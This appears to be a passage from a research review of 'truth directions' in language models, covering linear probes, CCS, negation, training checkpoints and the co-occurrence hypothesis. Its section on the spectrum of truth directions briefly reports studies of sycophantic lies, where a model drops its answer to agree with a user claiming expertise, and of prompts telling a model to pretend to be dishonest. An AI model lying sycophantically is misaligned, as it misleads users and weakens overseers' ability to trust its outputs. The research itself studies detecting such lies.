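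Falsehoods in a prompt can also mislead a model simply because it copies them. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) gave eleven language models classification tasks with worked examples in the prompt. When the examples were systematically mislabeled, GPT-J's accuracy fell from 66% to 37%, and it increasingly chose the particular wrong label that the examples had used. Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to late attention heads that attend to earlier examples and copy their labels. Removing five of these heads, about 1% of the model's total, reduced the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect prompts by 39% on average.

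Copying could explain some of the Llama result too, since the false sentences all named languages that the model might repeat. But it may not explain all of it, because GPT-J also lost accuracy, though only about half as much, when the labels in the prompt were random and offered no consistent pattern to copy. Halawi and colleagues also suggest that the copying heads sit in late layers because they respond to whether an example is correct, and that earlier layers do not yet represent this. If so, copying would itself rely on a truth signal. Putting false sentences about, say, capital cities before a question about languages would reduce the ambiguity, because the model would have no language to copy.

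The truth co-occurrence hypothesis predicts this result, but the result is weak evidence about where the truth direction came from. The test measures how a trained model uses context, and a model that had learned to recognize unreliable sources, as the persona hypothesis proposes, would show the same sensitivity.

### Pythia-6.9B during training

The origin of the direction is easier to study in Pythia-6.9B because its developers, the research group EleutherAI, saved copies of the model during training. Ravfogel and colleagues gave 15 of these copies (checkpoints) groups of four CounterFact statements, with the first three either all true or all false. At the fourth statement, they measured how often the model's top choice was the correct word, how much less certain the model was after a false context than after a true one (the entropy gap), and how well a linear probe could tell the two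 contexts apart. The probe therefore detects whether the preceding statements are true, unlike the usual truth probe, which classifies the statement it reads.

| Training step | Correct completions | Entropy gap | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 0.242 | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 0.547 | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 0.655 | 0.355 | 0.754 |
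| 80,000 | 0.822 | 0.419 | 0.799 |
| 130,000 | 0.858 | 0.565 | 0.783 |
| 143,000 | 0.875 | 0.518 | 0.831 |

Training creates the signal. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) supports this with a different model, Llama-3.1-8B. On statements about animals, probes reached an AUC of 1.0 with the trained weights and only 0.50 to 0.58 with random ones. Pythia's score before training was 0.383, well below the 0.5 expected by chance, which suggests that the probe scores are noisy and that small differences between rows mean little.

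Ravfogel and colleagues see a resemblance to the two phases in the table, because the entropy gap keeps widening late in training, when the model has few facts left to learn. But the resemblance is weak, since the model in the artificial world had memorized everything long before the truth direction appeared. In Pythia, the entropy gap had already reached about 40% of its final size at step 3,000, when the model could complete only a quarter of the facts. The researchers suggest that the phases overlap because training keeps introducing new facts, so Pythia may be memorizing some while it already tracks the truth of others. That is plausible, but the table can't confirm it because it only gives averages over all facts. Testing this would require following individual facts to see whether each is memorized before it affects the truth signal.

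Evidence from other models about the later stages is mixed. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, fitted linear probes to 360 checkpoints of a model with 7 billion parameters, using true and false answers from TruthfulQA. Accuracy rose early in training and then fluctuated, without a long second rise. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, studied the answers of OLMo3 models instead of their activations. Their prompts gave obvious truths and falsehoods as examples, then either a claim that sounds false but is true, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, or a common misconception. The models repeatedly switched between judging what is true and judging what sounds true, sometimes from one checkpoint to the next. CounterFact statements do not separate truth from plausibility in this way, so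 the fairly smooth rise in Pythia may be weak evidence about harder claims.

In Pythia, Ravfogel and colleagues saw no sign that layer normalization creates the separation between true and false, as it does in their circuit. The signal instead grew gradually over many layers. This doesn't contradict their theorem, which concerns a network where normalization is the only step able to compare a subject with its attribute. Pythia also has nonlinear feedforward blocks, which could make the comparison themselves. Ravfogel and colleagues present their circuit as one way a truth direction can arise, and they expect pretrained models to use additional or different mechanisms.

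## How the account fits what truth directions track

In the artificial world, one truth bit applies to a whole example. The bit concerns a single relation without negation and depends on facts the network has memorized, and the most common answer counts as true. Studies of truth directions in large models are relevant to each of these simplifications.

### The statement and its context

Both statements in an artificial example share a truth bit, so "this statement is false" and "this text is unreliable" are equivalent. In the trained one-layer network, the signal at x′ reflects the truth of the earlier statement, whereas CCS and the probes of Marks and Tegmark measure the truth of the statement being judged. If real models used one direction to represent both a statement's truth and the text's reliability, unrelated falsehoods earlier in a text would make a later statement look less true.

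In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured how preceding sentences move a statement along a truth direction. In one example, the premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in winter there. The statement to judge is that "June" is the correct answer to the question of when New York has its shortest days. They fitted probes to statements without premises, then added the premises. With a difference-in-means probe on Llama-2 7B, the average probability of truth rose from 0.49 to 0.71 after supporting premises and fell to 0.31 after contradicting ones.

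Premises that should not have affected the probe's output also shifted it. On average, an unrelated premise shifted it 79% as much as the relevant premise did, and a premise of random characters shifted it 68% as much. For a logistic-regression probe, the figures were 90% and 104%.

Schouten and colleagues wrote before the co-occurrence hypothesis appeared, and their result fits it only loosely. Random characters are neither true nor false, so part of the shift must have another cause. The hypothesis predicts that falsehoods push later statements towards "false" and truths towards "true", but the scores measure only the size of each shift, not its direction. The probability comes from comparing two versions of each statement, one ending in "correct" and the other in "incorrect". If an unreliable context moved both versions equally towards "false", the change would mostly cancel out.

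They also moved the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" in Llama-2 13B. This made supported statements less probable, by about ten percentage points at most, and contradicted statements more probable. A statement's position along the direction therefore influences where the model places later statements, as the hypothesis requires. But the influence depended on the logical relation between the sentences. A signal that only marked the text as unreliable would not have made contradicted statements more probable.

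The Pythia experiment comes closer to the prediction, since a probe at the fourth statement could classify whether the first three were true. But Ravfogel and colleagues fitted that probe to the contexts, so its direction may differ from the one that separates true individual statements from false ones.

### Negation

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's multi-layer probes on LLaMA 30B. Probes trained on other topics classified scientific facts with 81 to 83% accuracy. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37 to 41%, which is below chance. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53 to 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that coincided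 with truth in the training data, such as being true and containing no negation, or being true and commonly believed.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions instead of one. They modeled the activation of a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G separates true from false in both forms, while the separation along t_P reverses under negation. Affirmative statements therefore separate along t_G + t_P, and negated ones along t_G − t_P. A difference-in-means probe trained only on affirmative statements learns t_G + t_P. On negated statements, the gap between its scores for true and false is proportional to

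(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the sum of a general truth direction, t_G, and a polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, which reverses sign for negated statements. If t_P is longer than t_G, the probe gets negated statements backwards. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves t_G. A classifier built on this analysis in *Truth is Universal* reached 94% accuracy on simple statements.

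Other results support a general truth direction. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities and their negations. These probes classified negated statements about Spanish translations with 96% accuracy in the 13B model and 99% in the 70B model. Garg found that classifiers given only the wording reached 50%. *Social Priors* (2026) applied the method of Bürger and colleagues to Qwen3-32B and obtained an AUC of 1.0 within affirmative statements and within negated ones.

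The balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. For *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in the middle layers t_G accounted for more than t_P. Poulis and colleagues concluded that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in the model's processing rather than its final representation of truth. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on affirmative city statements had an AUC near 0 on negated ones, so they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones.

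The one-layer circuit would produce this early signal, though none of these papers makes the comparison. The circuit detects whether the stated attribute matches the memorized one, so it would reverse the truth values of negated statements, like the simple association that Marks and Tegmark suspected in early layers. To compute t_G, a model must combine the match with the presence of "not", a step that the artificial data never require. A model could still learn that step from co-occurrence if negated truths also appear near other truths. The circuit would then account for only part of the general direction.

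### One truth direction or many

The single-relation experiments left open whether statements about different subjects share a truth direction. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) begin to address this question in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on five types of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgments. A probe trained on any one type transferred well to the others.

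There are also two sets of lies. In the sycophantic set, the model abandons its original answer to a science question to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the "expectation-inverted" set, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement goes against the user's expectation and counts as the lie. Probes trained on one of the five types scored close to chance on these sets, with an AUC of about 0.55. A probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0 on the inverted set, where the labels are reversed, so the instruction to be dishonest seems to have disturbed the signal.

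A probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each as the best specialized probe, so a general direction exists, although training on a single domain can miss it. To find directions of different breadth, Ying and colleagues fitted a probe to all domains, removed its direction from the activations, fitted another and repeated the process. Five successive perpendicular directions worked in every domain. After removing these and other shared directions, they found more that worked in one domain but were close to chance elsewhere. They concluded that truth directions form a spectrum from general to specific.

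The co-occurrence hypothesis offers a reason for truth directions that generalize across subjects. If a false claim about medicine makes a false claim about history more likely in the same text, a signal shared between subjects improves prediction. A single truth bit does not account for sources whose reliability varies by subject, such as a website that is wrong about vaccines but right about football. That variation could explain narrower directions.

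The steering results are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Ying and colleagues steered an 8B Llama model on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type. Steering along domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, a gain of about 5% in the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one. Steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07, a loss of about 7% in those odds. According to the hypothesis, a shared truth signal forms because it improves predictions, so one would expect steering along the general direction to favor correct answers.

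Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which would make it a poor tool for factual questions. It may also have no effect of its own and be only the sum of narrower directions that affect the model's output. The earlier steering experiment on Llama-3-8B does not resolve this, because it used statements about languages both to find the direction and to test it.

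The hypothesis covers only pretraining, but some of the division between kinds of truth arises later. Probes trained on other types of truth reached an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the 70B base model and 0.62 in the chat version.

### Facts the model has not memorized

The one-layer circuit cannot check a claim against a fact the network has not learned. This problem rarely arises in the artificial world, where the network memorizes the facts before it develops a truth direction, but large models have learned only some facts.

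Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, compared familiar facts with more obscure ones in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Vicidomini took pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", subtracted one sentence's activation from the other's, and used the direction along which these differences were largest (the dominant direction) as a classifier. The table compares this classifier's AUC with that of an ordinary linear probe.

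| Statements | Dominant direction | Linear probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The model could reproduce the common facts, but it completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact prompts correctly. Vicidomini reports that the gap widens as the share of unknown facts rises, and infers that the truth signal then spreads over more directions. In this model, though, the gap grows by only 0.011 between the first two rows, which is weak evidence because one of those rows has only 45 pairs. Mixing different kinds of material has a much larger effect. Vicidomini attributes that effect to differences between the truth directions for different categories of fact. These differences follow a similar pattern across 14 models.

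A wider gap shows that the dominant direction is no longer the best one. It does not show that the signal needs several directions, because a linear probe also uses only one.

The drop in the linear probe's own score, from 0.989 to 0.854, is more relevant to the circuit, which should fail on unknown facts. But the drop is smaller than the circuit alone would produce. If a probe separated the known 32% perfectly and had no information about the rest, its AUC would be at most 1 − ½(0.68)², or about 0.77. The probe seems to detect truth even for some facts the model fails to produce, possibly because recognizing a correct answer takes less knowledge than recalling it. The 32% is also a lower bound, since it counts only answers that appear within eight tokens.

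A model can also judge some statements it must work out rather than look up. Poulis and colleagues tested arithmetic and statements about how many cities on a list are in a given country. For these tasks, truth became readable in later layers than it did for simple facts, and probes trained on easier versions transferred poorly to harder ones. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of two had an AUC of 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five.

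A probe trained on arithmetic with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, averaged 0.96 on factual statements at layer 25. Unless the model has memorized most such sums, it uses the same direction for truths it computes and truths it recalls, and a circuit that only looks up stored pairs would not produce this shared direction. Probes trained on arithmetic with two operations transferred weakly to factual statements, but transfer rose to 0.96 when Poulis and colleagues preceded each statement with a request to assess it. This fits the broader idea that a model represents truth where doing so helps it predict the next token, since the answer to such a request depends on whether the statement is true.

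### Truth and what the corpus treats as true

Burns had guessed that models represent roughly what a person would call true. In the artificial world, a claim is true if it is the most common one. A direction that tracked either what people accept or what is most common would pass most tests of a truth direction, because common, accepted and true claims are mostly the same.

CCS has a more basic problem, because it has no labels to guide it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can minimize its loss. Let h be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the others, and let the probe output p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then

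consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence loss = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

The probe has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to each question is h. The proof does not show that a linear probe can express every such property or that training will find it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS did no better than chance on the reviews, but many of its runs identified the random word perfectly. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, CCS predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, they stated in the prompt that Alice always misclassifies texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS runs gave her wrong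 answer for such texts. Levinstein and Herrmann found a cruder failure on their own data, where CCS learned only which statement of each pair contained a negation.

Farquhar and colleagues caution that CCS may have detected only whether the final label repeated the word in Alice's stated opinion, rather than finding a representation of her beliefs.

These objections apply to CCS more than to probes trained on labels, because the labels limit which features a probe can learn. But Farquhar and colleagues also expect, more broadly, that language models represent the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, because doing so helps predict text on the internet. The co-occurrence hypothesis relies on the same reasoning, which applies to beliefs whether or not they are true.

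This becomes exact if false examples in the artificial world use a second fixed answer, f(x), instead of random attributes, so that they always pair France with Rome. A model that ignores the truth bit does best by giving g(x′) probability ρ and f(x′) probability 1 − ρ, for an average loss of H₂(ρ). A model that knows the bit has a loss of 0. The saving is H₂(ρ), as before, but swapping the two sets of answers would now leave it unchanged, because H₂(ρ) = H₂(1 − ρ). The model benefits from tracking which set a text follows. A probe trained on labelled statements could find that signal, but only the labels would determine which set counts as true.

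Ravfogel and colleagues did not analyze this case. Their one-layer circuit would fail here if both sets were equally common, because with uniform attention each answer would cancel the subject's contribution to the same degree, and true and false statements would produce vectors of equal length. A larger network could still learn which answers belong together. In the original set-up, the true answer stands out because it is the only predictable one.

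In Krestnikov's experiments, the preference for correct solutions depended on whether the errors were predictable. The model with 86 million parameters preferred correct solutions to ones with random errors, but neither it nor three smaller models preferred them to solutions that followed one consistent false rule. The models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training examples followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did.

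Errors can have this effect even without following a single simple rule. In another experiment, one digit of the problem determined which of several errors appeared. Models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters could learn this pattern, and the correct solution's share was 43 to 45%, compared with 54 to 57% when errors were random. The correct solution still had a higher probability than the specific wrong solution used in training. Krestnikov's corpora mix correct and wrong solutions to the same problems, so they test which answer training favors, not whether a model would separate two bodies of claims that appear in different texts.

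Real falsehoods are less symmetrical than this. Rival conspiracy theories contradict each other, but their supporters share most ordinary beliefs with everyone else, so true claims are usually the most common ones. That advantage comes from frequency, so it disappears when people repeat a misconception more often than they correct it.

Wen and colleagues found that OLMo3 models switch between judging what is true and judging what sounds true. These switches do not look like ordinary noise, because performance on ten common datasets stayed stable and one further training step barely changed the models' answers. In a related test, averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. Wen and colleagues suggest that general circuits compete with shallower ones for limited capacity, and that recent training data may determine which prevail.

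They tested the models with prompts, so it is unclear whether the truth direction itself changes at these moments. But all the checkpoints came from training on randomly shuffled data, so the tendency of true statements to appear together would have stayed about the same throughout. The incentive to track truth therefore stayed roughly constant while the models' judgments changed, so it cannot alone determine whether a model relies on truth or plausibility.
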